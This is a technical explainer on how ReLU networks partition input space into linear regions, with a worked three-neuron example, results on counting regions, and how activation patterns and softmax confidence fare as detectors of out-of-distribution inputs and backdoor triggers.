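# Detecting anomalous inputs and model behavior from the linear regions of neural networks

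## How a ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights and biases. Training adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a bias to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

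A ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided cells called linear regions, usually an enormous number of them. Within each region, the network is exactly an affine function, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Every input lies in one of these regions, and running the network on the input shows which one. Researchers have therefore tried to use the regions to detect anomalous inputs, because a photograph unlike the training data, or an input containing a hidden trigger, might fall in a region where ordinary inputs do not.

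### A network with three neurons

A network small enough to draw has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The network's output is h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃. The number inside each bracket is the neuron's pre-activation, its value before the ReLU is applied. A neuron is on if its pre-activation is positive; otherwise it is off and contributes nothing to the output. The input's activation pattern lists the state of each neuron, with 1 for on and 0 for off. At the point (0.2, 0.3), the pre-activations are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the pattern is 111 and the output is 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.3.

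Each neuron switches on or off along the line where its pre-activation is zero. Here, those lines are the two axes and the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 1, which divide the plane into seven regions. Three bits allow eight patterns, but 000 is impossible because x₁ and x₂ cannot both be at or below zero and add up to at least 1.

| Pattern | Inputs that have it | Output there |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 |
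| 110 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ + 2x₂ |
| 101 | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| 011 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 |
| 100 | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ |
| 010 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 2x₂ |
| 001 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |

A linear region is the set of inputs that share one pattern. The region of 111 is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other six are unbounded. All seven are polytopes, which are convex shapes with flat faces. Some authors, including Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), reserve "polytope" for bounded shapes, but much of the work on neural networks also uses it for unbounded ones.

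### One pattern, one affine map

The last column of the table comes from a single observation. For inputs with a given pattern, ReLU does nothing more than multiply each pre-activation by that neuron's bit. With a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the three bits, the output of the small network is

a₁x₁ + 2a₂x₂ − a₃(1 − x₁ − x₂) = (a₁ + a₃)x₁ + (2a₂ + a₃)x₂ − a₃

Setting all three bits to 1 gives 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 1, which is 0.3 at (0.2, 0.3), as before.

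A ReLU network of any depth is affine on each region of inputs where every ReLU's bit (1 if active, 0 if inactive) stays fixed. Let Wᵢ and bᵢ be the weight matrix and bias vector of layer i, and let Dᵢ be the diagonal matrix with that layer's bits on its diagonal. The first layer outputs D₁(W₁x + b₁), so the second layer's pre-activations are W₂D₁W₁x + W₂D₁b₁ + b₂, which are still affine in x. Substituting through the remaining layers gives f(x) = Ax + b, where A is the product of the weight matrices with the bit matrices between them, and b collects the constants.

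The same substitution shows that the region is convex. It makes every neuron's pre-activation an affine function of x, so a neuron is on when x satisfies one linear inequality and off when x satisfies the opposite one. A network with N neurons gives N such inequalities. Each restricts x to a half-space, and the intersection of half-spaces is convex. Some of the inequalities may be redundant. In the region of 001, for example, x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 already imply x₁ + x₂ < 1, so the third neuron doesn't add a side to the region.

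*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) derives in closed form the linear classifier that a piecewise linear network applies in each linear region (a polytope). The paper uses these classifiers to explain decisions, because all inputs in a region share one classifier and therefore one exact account of which input features drove the decision. A detector can instead use the region to identify which computation the network applied, since inputs from different regions have usually gone through different formulas.

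### Layers as maxima of affine functions

Another description of the partition comes from approximation theory, where a spline is a function assembled from simple pieces. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, proved that a large class of networks are compositions of one kind of spline, the max-affine spline. It takes several affine functions and returns the largest:

s(x) = max over r = 1, …, R of (αᵣ · x + βᵣ)

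The slopes αᵣ and offsets βᵣ determine both the spline's values and how it partitions the input space. A layer with K outputs consists of K such splines, each with its own slopes and offsets.

ReLU is the case R = 2. One piece is the constant zero and the other is the pre-activation; h₃, for instance, is the larger of 0 and 1 − x₁ − x₂. Max-pooling, a step in many image networks that keeps only the largest value in a small patch, is also a case, with one piece for each entry in the patch. To determine the affine map of a network with max-pooling, one needs to know which entry of each patch is largest as well as the ReLU bits. The theorem covers convolutional and residual networks, the standard image classifiers used in most of the detection experiments.

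A max-affine spline is always convex, but a composition of several may not be, which Balestriero and Baraniuk attribute to negative weights. In the small network, the minus sign in front of h₃ makes the function non-convex. Across the diagonal from the triangle into the region of 110, the slopes drop from (2, 3) to (1, 2), which cannot happen in a convex function. The composition is still affine within each region, so the output for every input x is A[x]x + B[x], where the matrix A[x] and the vector B[x] depend only on which region x is in. In a classifier, each row of A[x] is a template for one class, and the class score is the inner product of the input with that template, plus a constant. The templates generally differ from region to region.

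The regions of a single layer also have a shape that geometers know well. A Voronoi diagram starts from a set of centres and assigns every point to the nearest one, as one might assign houses to the nearest post office. A power diagram gives each centre a handicap. Every centre μ has a radius term, rad, and a point x belongs to the centre with the smallest value of

‖x − μ‖² − rad

so a larger radius term wins more territory. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, proved that the regions of any max-affine layer form a power diagram. For a ReLU layer, the centre of a pattern is the sum of the weight rows of the neurons that are on. Its radius term is the squared length of that sum plus twice the sum of those neurons' biases.

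This follows from expanding the square, which leaves ‖x‖², the same for every centre, minus twice the sum of the pre-activations of the neurons that the pattern counts as on. The result is smallest for the pattern with the largest sum. The sum is largest when it includes every positive pre-activation and no negative one, which is the pattern ReLU produces.

The weight rows of the small network are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), which add up to (0, 0). The all-on pattern therefore has its centre at (0, 0), with a radius term of 2. The all-off pattern includes no rows, so its centre is also (0, 0), but its radius term is 0. Because the two patterns share a centre and the all-off pattern has the smaller radius term, no input falls in the all-off pattern's cell, which is the missing eighth region.

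A region's "centre" may not be in its middle. The triangle's centre, for example, is one of its corners. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes the regions as a "Voronoi-like" tiling with a local expert for each tile, and notes that a centre may lie outside its own region. Balestriero and colleagues found that the centres in a trained residual network moved away from their regions as depth increased. An input's distance from its region's centre therefore does not directly measure how typical the input is.

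The power-diagram work has two further results relevant to detection. First, an ordinary forward pass is enough to locate an input's cell, because it evaluates each neuron once. Comparing the input with every centre would be infeasible, since K neurons can have up to 2ᴷ patterns. Second, the regions share the neurons' weights, so one cannot in general alter a single region without affecting others. If the bias of h₃ rises from 1 to 1.5, for example, the diagonal line moves outwards, four of the seven regions get a new formula and the other three shrink. Editing a network's weights to plant a behavior in one region therefore risks disturbing others, although the disturbance may be too small to notice.

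### Boundaries that bend

Each first-layer neuron switches on or off across a full hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The boundaries of deeper neurons can bend, as *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) explains for the second layer. A second-layer neuron's pre-activation is affine on each cell created by the first layer, but the formula changes from cell to cell, so the zero set is straight inside a cell and may turn at its edge. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) defines this "bent hyperplane" as the preimage of an ordinary hyperplane in the deeper neuron's input space, meaning the set of network inputs that the earlier layers map to that hyperplane.

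Adding a ReLU to the small network's output shows this bending. The output becomes ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃), and the new neuron switches where h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃ = 0. Inside the triangle, this boundary is the segment 2x₁ + 3x₂ = 1, from (1/2, 0) to (0, 1/3). At (1/2, 0), h₂ turns off and the boundary continues into region 101 as 2x₁ + x₂ = 1. At (0, 1/3), h₁ turns off and the boundary continues as x₁ + 3x₂ = 1. The expression h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃ is never zero in the other four regions. The new boundary is therefore a line with two bends that splits three of the seven regions, making ten in total.

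The angle of each bend depends only on the slopes on its two sides, not on the biases. Balestriero and colleagues derive that the cosine of this angle is the inner product of the two slope vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Here the boundary turns by about 30 degrees at (1/2, 0) and by about 15 degrees at (0, 1/3).

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that, apart from exceptional cases, a neuron's boundary in a fully connected network bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. One can use these bends to work out which layer each neuron belongs to. If the boundaries of connected neurons also intersect, one can recover the weights and biases of the hidden layers, up to reordering and rescaling the neurons. A detector that reads the activation pattern of one input, or of a few points around it, uses only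 a small part of the information in the full arrangement of boundaries.

Each further layer cuts the existing cells into smaller ones and never removes a cut. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) shows the cells of a five-layer convolutional network that separates photographs of Egyptian cats from those of tabbies. Even a single plane through three training images in the network's 4,096-dimensional input space contains a very large number of cells, packed more densely in some places than in others. The boundary between the two kinds of cat is a single hyperplane from the last layer, folded many times when mapped back through the earlier layers.

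Depth also makes the term "linear region" ambiguous. In the ten-region network, four of the patterns have the new neuron off, and all four give the same output, zero. The network therefore has ten regions if we count patterns, but seven if we count the distinct affine pieces of the function. Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions in the literature, two based on patterns and four on the function alone. Detectors mostly use patterns, so the definition by pattern is the useful one for them, although under it a new pattern need not change what the network computes.

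### Crossing a single boundary

The Hamming distance between two activation patterns is the number of positions at which they differ. Regions that share a face are normally at distance 1, because crossing the face switches one neuron. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) uses this fact to build a graph with a node for each region and an edge between any two regions whose patterns differ in exactly one bit. In this graph, the triangle 111 is connected to 110, 101 and 011. It touches the region of 100 only at the corner (1, 0), where two lines cross, and the distance between their patterns is 2.

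Flipping one bit changes the matrix A by a matrix of rank one, whose rows are all multiples of a single row. An active neuron contributes to A the product of a column, which gives the neuron's effect on each output, and a row, which gives each input's effect on the neuron's pre-activation. When the neuron turns off, only this product drops out. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) write the difference between A before and after the flip as crᵀ, where c is the column and rᵀ is the row. The small network has a single output, so its A has only one row, but suppose it had a second output, h₁ + h₃. When h₃ turns on, the slopes of the first output change by (1, 1) and those of the second by (−1, −1). In a classifier with a thousand outputs, flipping one neuron likewise adds a multiple of the same row to each of A's thousand rows.

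Continuity further restricts the change, because the affine maps of two neighboring regions must agree on the face the regions share. The formulas for regions 111 and 110 differ by x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is zero on the diagonal between the regions and grows in magnitude with distance from it.

These facts are the main reason to expect neighboring regions to behave alike. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, which calls an activation pattern a "spline code", Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) expect nearby polytopes to have similar affine maps and therefore similar meanings. The rank-one fact alone supports a weaker claim, because it limits the directions in which the map can change but not the amount. A neuron with large weights can make the output much steeper just past the boundary. Changes also accumulate across flips, so the change in A between two patterns at Hamming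 distance k can have rank as high as k. Because Hamming distance only counts flipped neurons, two pairs of regions at the same distance may differ greatly in how far their functions diverge.

### What the regions might detect

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual setup, in which a scoring function assigns each input a number and the detector flags the input if the number exceeds a threshold. Benchmarks separate far OOD inputs from near ones. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, far inputs include handwritten digits and pictures of textures, while near inputs include photographs from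 CIFAR-100, a related collection with other classes.

Backdoor discovery instead targets behavior that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small sticker in the corner of an image. The rest of the input may look ordinary, so any anomaly would be in the computation that the trigger sets off, which the input's linear region records.

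A runtime monitor runs alongside a deployed network and warns when a decision lacks support in the training data. Runtime monitoring overlaps with OOD detection, but a monitor must check each decision as the network makes it, so it must use little compute and have a threshold set in advance.

The evaluations repeatedly use two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one. If four normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four anomalous ones score 2.5, 3.5, 5 and 6, the anomalous input scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 81%. Guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the false positive rate when the detector's threshold is set to give a true positive rate of 95%. That threshold accepts 95% of one class, often the normal inputs, and FPR95 is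 the share of the other class that it wrongly accepts, so lower is better. Papers differ on which class they treat as positive, so two FPR95 figures are comparable only under the same convention.

Neither number depends on how rare anomalies are in practice. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs produces about fifty false alarms for every anomalous input.

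Region-based detectors rely on the hypothesis that unusual inputs, or unusual computation, show up as unusual regions. Yahiaoui and colleagues describe a similar key hypothesis for a broader family of methods, that normal inputs concentrate in a typical part of a network's internal representation while OOD inputs tend to fall farther away. Black and colleagues made a version of the hypothesis into an explicit prediction. They think certain directions in a network's internal values carry meanings only within some range, and that polytopes should mark where that range ends. Strictly speaking, all this applies only to networks with exact regions, which transformers lack because they use smooth activations and attention.

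The three-neuron network shows how the hypothesis could fail. Suppose the training inputs all lie close to (0.2, 0.3). The input (3, 4) has the pattern 110, which no training input had, and a detector would be right to flag it. The input (0.9, 0.05) is also well away from the data, but it has the same pattern as the training inputs, 111. If the training inputs instead fill the whole triangle, (0.51, 0.51) gets a new pattern even though it is very close to ordinary points. A pattern records only the sign of each pre-activation, so a neuron that is barely on looks the same as one that is strongly on. With thousands of neurons, the regions are far smaller, which makes both anomalies and normal new inputs less likely to share a region with the training data.

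## How many regions there are, and why most inputs land in an unseen one

The simplest region-based detector would record the activation pattern of every training input and flag any new input whose pattern was not recorded. It could work only if ordinary new inputs usually repeat a recorded pattern. This depends largely on how many regions the network has compared with the number of training examples.

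### Regions from a single layer

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a hyperplane, so counting regions means counting the pieces into which hyperplanes cut a space. Zaslavsky published the answer in 1975. As Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, state it, m hyperplanes in n dimensions make at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

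regions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m hyperplanes. An arrangement reaches this maximum when its hyperplanes are in general position. In the plane, that means no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Random weights satisfy the condition with probability 1.

Three lines can make 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, as in the three-neuron network. Twenty lines can make at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211, so a layer of twenty neurons with two inputs can produce only a tiny share of the about one million patterns that twenty bits allow.

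This restriction disappears when the layer has at least as many inputs as neurons. The sum then includes every C(m, k) and equals 2ᵐ, so every pattern can occur. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. A layer of 100 neurons that reads those pixels can make 2¹⁰⁰ regions, which is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁵ for every training image.

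### What depth can add

A ReLU network with N neurons has at most 2ᴺ activation patterns, and so at most 2ᴺ regions. Montúfar and colleagues showed that extra layers can multiply the number of regions by folding the input space. For example, two neurons can compute ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. The next layer receives the same values from both intervals, so any boundary it places between 0 and 1 appears twice in the input space. With p neurons instead of two, the boundary appears p times, and each further layer can fold the result again.

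Suppose a network has n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L, none narrower than n₀. The construction shows that some choice of weights gives at least

⌊n₁/n₀⌋^n₀ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/n₀⌋^n₀ × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, n₀)]

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With two inputs, a single layer of 100 neurons makes at most 5,051 regions. Ten layers of ten neurons can make at least 25⁹ × 56, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. For a fixed width of at least twice the number of inputs, this lower bound grows exponentially with the number of layers.

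For 784-pixel images, a layer needs at least 1,568 neurons before its rounded ratio reaches 2 and it multiplies the number of regions in the formula. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) shows that a deep network with N neurons can have more regions than every single-layer network with N neurons only if N exceeds the input dimension. Otherwise, a single layer can already reach the maximum of 2ᴺ regions.

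### What networks have in practice

The folding construction relies on carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, instead studied the average number of regions over random weights and biases. For a network with N neurons and n inputs, where N is at least n, they proved that the average number of regions per unit volume of input space is at most

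(T × N)ⁿ / n!

The constant T depends on how steep the neurons' pre-activations are and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth doesn't appear separately in the formula. The same paper argues heuristically that the average number of regions over the whole input space is at most about Nⁿ/n!, roughly the count for a single layer of N neurons.

Along a line through input space, a region ends wherever some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero. The line can therefore cross many more regions than there are neurons only if a typical neuron switches on and off many times. Its pre-activation must oscillate around zero, which requires either very steep slopes or the close coordination used in the folding construction. Random weights rarely produce either, and Hanin and Rolnick think gradient-based training has difficulty learning them.

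The theorem doesn't guarantee that trained networks stay within the bound, since T could grow during training. Hanin and Rolnick therefore trained networks on MNIST and counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images as training progressed. The count began near N²/2, as the formula predicts for two dimensions, dipped slightly and then recovered. They also trained a network of 96 neurons to memorize random labels for random points in the plane, which more regions should make easier. The formula predicted 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and training never raised the count by more than a small constant factor.

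Exact counts also show that small trained networks have far fewer regions than their architecture allows. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) listed every region of networks trained to separate three clusters of points. Networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons had about 5.0 million regions on average, while a single layer of 64 neurons would have 8.3 million. By the folding formula, some weights would give the same four-layer architecture at least 9.9 × 10¹⁰ regions, about 20,000 times as many as the trained networks had.

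*Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2022) found that, for a fixed number of neurons with random weights, shallow networks tend to have more linear regions than deep ones. If a network has n layers with one neuron each, the expected number of linear pieces is at most 1 + 2(3/4)ⁿ⁻¹, which approaches 1 as n grows. In such a network, a neuron that is off stops the input from affecting any later layer.

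### Why "surprisingly few" is still too many

For image classifiers, these results lower the estimate, but it remains enormous. With n = 784 pixels and N = 10,000 neurons, the upper bound of 2ᴺ is about 10³⁰¹⁰, while Nⁿ/n! is about 10¹²⁰⁵. If there are fewer neurons than pixels, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is 2ᴺ per unit volume, so it offers no improvement for the layer of 100 neurons.

Such totals exaggerate the problem because they count regions across every possible grid of pixels, and most grids look like static. Natural images probably lie near a surface of much lower dimension, called a manifold. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) reports that the number of regions on such a surface does not grow exponentially with the dimension of the surrounding input space. But even a modest number of dimensions leaves far more regions than examples. By Hanin and Rolnick's estimate,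 a network with 1,000 neurons would have about 1000¹⁰/10!, or 3 × 10²³, regions on a flat ten-dimensional slice of the input space.

The regions are also narrow. In a companion paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick found that in untrained networks the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary scales like 1/N, where N is the number of neurons. Doubling the number of neurons therefore roughly halves the distance an input can move before its pattern changes.

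A test image falls in an occupied region only if it agrees with some training image on every neuron, and the chance of this can fall quickly as the number of neurons grows. Suppose the test image agrees with its closest match on each neuron with probability 99%, independently. The whole pattern then matches 37% of the time with 100 neurons and 0.004% of the time with 1,000. Real neurons are not independent, so the true figures will differ.

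### Counting regions is hard, but finding an input's region is easy

Detectors don't need a count of the regions, and computing one is intractable in general. Stargalla and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a linear region that they identified. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The binomial formula gives the exact count only for hyperplanes in general position, so it doesn't contradict this result. The hard cases are special arrangements, such as those in which many hyperplanes meet at one point.

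It is NP-hard to decide whether a network with two hidden layers computes more than one affine piece. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Wang had proved a similar result for networks whose depth grows with the number of inputs. Stargalla and colleagues prove theirs by turning a logical formula into a network whose output is zero everywhere unless some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula. Deciding whether the network has a second piece would therefore decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

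Approximating the count is also hard. For networks with n inputs and three or more hidden layers, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of 2ⁿ of the true count unless P = NP. The results for deeper networks apply to the four definitions based on the function alone, so they do not directly cover counts of activation patterns. They are also worst-case results, and Stargalla and colleagues suggest that counting might be easier for networks trained by gradient descent.

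Listing regions quickly becomes infeasible. Gaines and Bi's algorithm starts from one region, solves an optimization problem for each neuron to find the region's neighbors, and then repeats this for every neighbor. Gaines and Bi stopped the search after 8 million regions on networks with 128 neurons and only eight or ten inputs.

Finding the region of a given input is easy by comparison, since it takes only an ordinary forward pass. Storing 100 bits for each of the 60,000 MNIST training images takes 750 kilobytes, and a computer can look up a new pattern in that list almost instantly. The simple detector is therefore feasible to build, but it would flag nearly every input.

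### How often inputs share a region

*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* measured how rarely inputs share a region. A hash function gives each item a short code, ideally a different one for each item, and He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, found that activation patterns behave in much this way. Their measure is the redundancy ratio. If n examples occupy m regions, the ratio is

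(n − m) / n

The ratio is 0 if every example has its own region and close to 1 if the examples fall in far fewer regions than there are examples. The fraction of examples that share a region is at most twice this ratio, and exactly twice when every shared region contains two examples.

He and colleagues found ratios near zero for standard image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In simpler, fully connected networks, the ratio fell to almost zero on both datasets as the layers widened. The narrowest networks trained on MNIST had a ratio near 1, because a layer of five neurons, for example, has at most 32 patterns for 60,000 images. On CIFAR-10, the narrowest five-layer networks had ratios of about 0.1 on the training images and 0.04 on the test images. An untrained network also gave almost every MNIST image its own pattern, so a unique pattern is weak evidence that the network has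 learned to recognize an image.

On tabular data, the number of input features matters too. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) counts the regions that hold training data in four small networks, each trained on 80% of its data set:

| Data | Features | Neurons | Training examples | Occupied regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy wave | 1 | 160 | 1,600 | 64 |
| Concentric circles | 2 | 160 | 1,600 | 530 |
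| Boston house prices | 13 | 40 | about 405 | 155 |
| FICO credit data | 35 | 160 | about 7,900 | 7,423 |

With one feature, a region holds 25 training examples on average. With 35 features and the same number of neurons, there are almost as many occupied regions as examples, and at most 12% of the examples share a region with another. An exact-match detector might be usable on the one-feature data set, but it would probably flag most new applicants on the 35-feature one.

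Both sets of measurements compare examples within one data set, but a detector compares test inputs with training inputs. If the two come from the same distribution, a test input should match a training input about as rarely as training inputs match each other. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) states that in deep networks "test samples overwhelmingly induce unseen activation patterns".

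Ji and colleagues met the problem when they tried to estimate a network's error separately in each region. A standard bound says that, with probability 1 − δ, the expected error in a region exceeds the error measured on its Nᵢ training examples by at most

√(ln(2/δ) / (2Nᵢ))

This margin is infinite for an empty region. A single example hardly helps, because the margin at 95% confidence is then 1.36 and an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take 185 training examples in the same region. Ji and colleagues had to use evidence from other regions to get a usable bound.

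Most ordinary inputs therefore fall in new regions, so a new region alone does not show that an input is anomalous. If 98% of ordinary test inputs fall in new regions, a detector that flags every new region has a false alarm rate of 98%, even if it catches every anomaly.

Stranger inputs do not necessarily spread over more regions. He et al. passed random noise through networks trained on MNIST and found a redundancy ratio above 0.8, so a thousand noise inputs would occupy fewer than 200 regions, whereas a thousand digits would occupy nearly a thousand. Their explanation is that training shrinks the regions around the data and leaves distant ones largely unchanged, which measurements of region diameters supported.

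The choice of noise may explain part of the effect, however. He et al. drew it from a ball of radius 1 around the origin, while an image with only ten fully white pixels is more than 3 units from the origin. The noise therefore filled a much smaller part of the input space than the digits did. They also didn't test whether the noise shared regions with training images, so the few regions it fell in may have contained no training images.

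### Three ways around the problem

The main ways for a detector to avoid exact matching over the whole network are to monitor fewer neurons, to accept patterns close to a recorded one, and to keep the numerical values that the bits leave out.

Using fewer neurons to define the regions merges many small regions into larger ones. Ten neurons have at most 1,024 activation patterns, so 60,000 training images would average about 59 per pattern. In He and colleagues' five-layer networks, almost every CIFAR-10 image had its own pattern in the first layer alone, while images shared patterns more often in later layers. The last layer's patterns also identified an image's class about as well as the whole network's patterns did. Ji and colleagues used only the last ReLU layer, mainly to keep the computation manageable. With fewer neurons, however, an anomaly is also more likely to share a pattern with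 the training data.

A detector can instead accept any input whose pattern is within a certain Hamming distance of a recorded one. For 100 neurons, about 79 million patterns lie within distance 5 of any one pattern. Even if the detector accepts all of these for each of the 60,000 training images, it accepts less than one in 10¹⁷ of the possible patterns. It can therefore allow for small differences and still separate ordinary inputs from anomalies, provided that ordinary inputs land near recorded patterns and anomalies don't.

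There is good evidence, at least on easy data, that patterns of the same class tend to be close together. He et al. classified each image by the classes of the recorded patterns most similar to its own, and reached accuracies of 98.6% to 99.5% on MNIST with five standard architectures. On CIFAR-10, with simple fully connected networks, the same approach reached only about 50%, similar to the networks' own accuracy. These results do not show that the patterns of unfamiliar inputs are far from the recorded ones.

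Hamming distance can also understate how far apart two regions are. Gaines and Bi point out that a path between them may have to cross one neuron's bent boundary several times, while Hamming distance counts each neuron at most once. They recommend counting the boundary crossings on the shortest path instead, but this requires searching through the regions in between.

Keeping the magnitudes addresses a different weakness, which is that the bits don't show how far an input lies outside a region. In the three-neuron network, the input (0.51, 0.51) lies just outside the triangle of pattern 111, and its third neuron has a pre-activation of −0.02. The input (3, 4) has the same pattern, 110, but its third neuron has a pre-activation of −6. If the training inputs fill the triangle, they give that neuron values between 0 and 1. A detector that stores this range can distinguish the near miss of −0.02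 from the much larger miss of −6. However, it has to store numbers instead of bits, and it needs a threshold for how far outside the range a value may fall before it raises an alarm.

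## Unbounded regions and false confidence far from the data

A classifier's confidence can serve as a simple anomaly score. The network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. If confidence were low on unfamiliar inputs, a detector could flag low-confidence inputs and ignore the linear regions.

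Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. This is because some linear regions extend to infinity, and the affine function on such a region keeps rising or falling without limit.

### Why confidence tends to 100%

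As α grows, the point αx moves away from the origin along the ray through the input x. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the ray cannot leave a region and later return to it. The number of regions is finite, so the ray crosses only finitely many boundaries. After the last crossing it stays in one region, which must be unbounded.

In this final region the network computes f(z) = Az + b, where A has one row aₖ for each class k. The logit of class k at αx is therefore

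α(aₖ · x) + bₖ

which is a straight line in α. Now let k be the class with the largest aₖ · x. Its lead over any other class j is α(aₖ − aⱼ) · x + bₖ − bⱼ, which grows without limit. The softmax probability of class k is

1 / (1 + the sum over other classes j of e^(−lead over j))

Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the probability tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no region's matrix A has two identical rows. Two classes can then tie for the largest aₖ · x only in exceptional directions, so the theorem holds for "almost any" input.

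The three-neuron network shows each step if it has two outputs, h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃ for the first class and h₁ + h₃ for the second. Scaling the input (0.25, 0.25) gives:

| Scale α | Input | Pattern | First logit minus second | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 111 | −0.5 | second class, 62% |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 110 | 1 | first class, 73% |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 110 | 2 | first class, 88% |
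| 10 | (2.5, 2.5) | 110 | 5 | first class, 99.3% |
| 20 | (5, 5) | 110 | 10 | first class, 99.995% |

From scale 2 onwards, the ray is in its final region, where the gap is exactly 0.5 times the scale. At scale 20, the network assigns nearly all the probability to a different class than the one that scored higher at the start.

The same network violates the condition in the region of 100. Both outputs equal x₁ there, so the two rows are identical and the confidence stays at 50% however far out the input is. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, and they know of no way to enforce them during training.

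Adjusting the softmax with temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't help because it only divides all logits by a constant. If the constant is 10, the example reaches 99.995% confidence at scale 200 instead of 20. The architecture matters more. Hein and colleagues also analyzed radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from the data, every bump fades to zero, so the logits become equal and the confidence falls to 1/K for K classes.

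*Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that ReLU networks can learn a linear relationship and extrapolate it correctly beyond the data if the training examples are diverse enough. In a classifier, however, linear extrapolation pushes the softmax output toward certainty as the input moves farther from the data, even if no training example supports the prediction.

### One extreme feature, and several networks

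A hospital record is more likely to contain one extreme laboratory value than to have every measurement twenty times too large. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) therefore scales one feature and holds the others fixed. By the same convexity argument, the input again ends up in one unbounded region. If that region's matrix has no zero entries, the prediction converges as the feature grows. If the matrix column for that feature also has no repeated entries, the confidence tends to 100%.

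Ulmer and Cinà extended the result to methods that combine several predictions. An ensemble averages separately trained networks, while Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random neurons switched off. Under the same condition on each network, four common uncertainty measures approach fixed values: the highest class probability, the variance of the predictions, the entropy of their average, and the mutual information between the prediction and the weights.

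The theorem shows only that uncertainty eventually stops changing with distance, so the fixed value it reaches can still be high. If three members of an ensemble become certain of one class and the other two become certain of another, the average prediction is 60% to 40%, which a detector could flag. Whether the uncertainty is high enough to be useful depends on how much the networks disagree.

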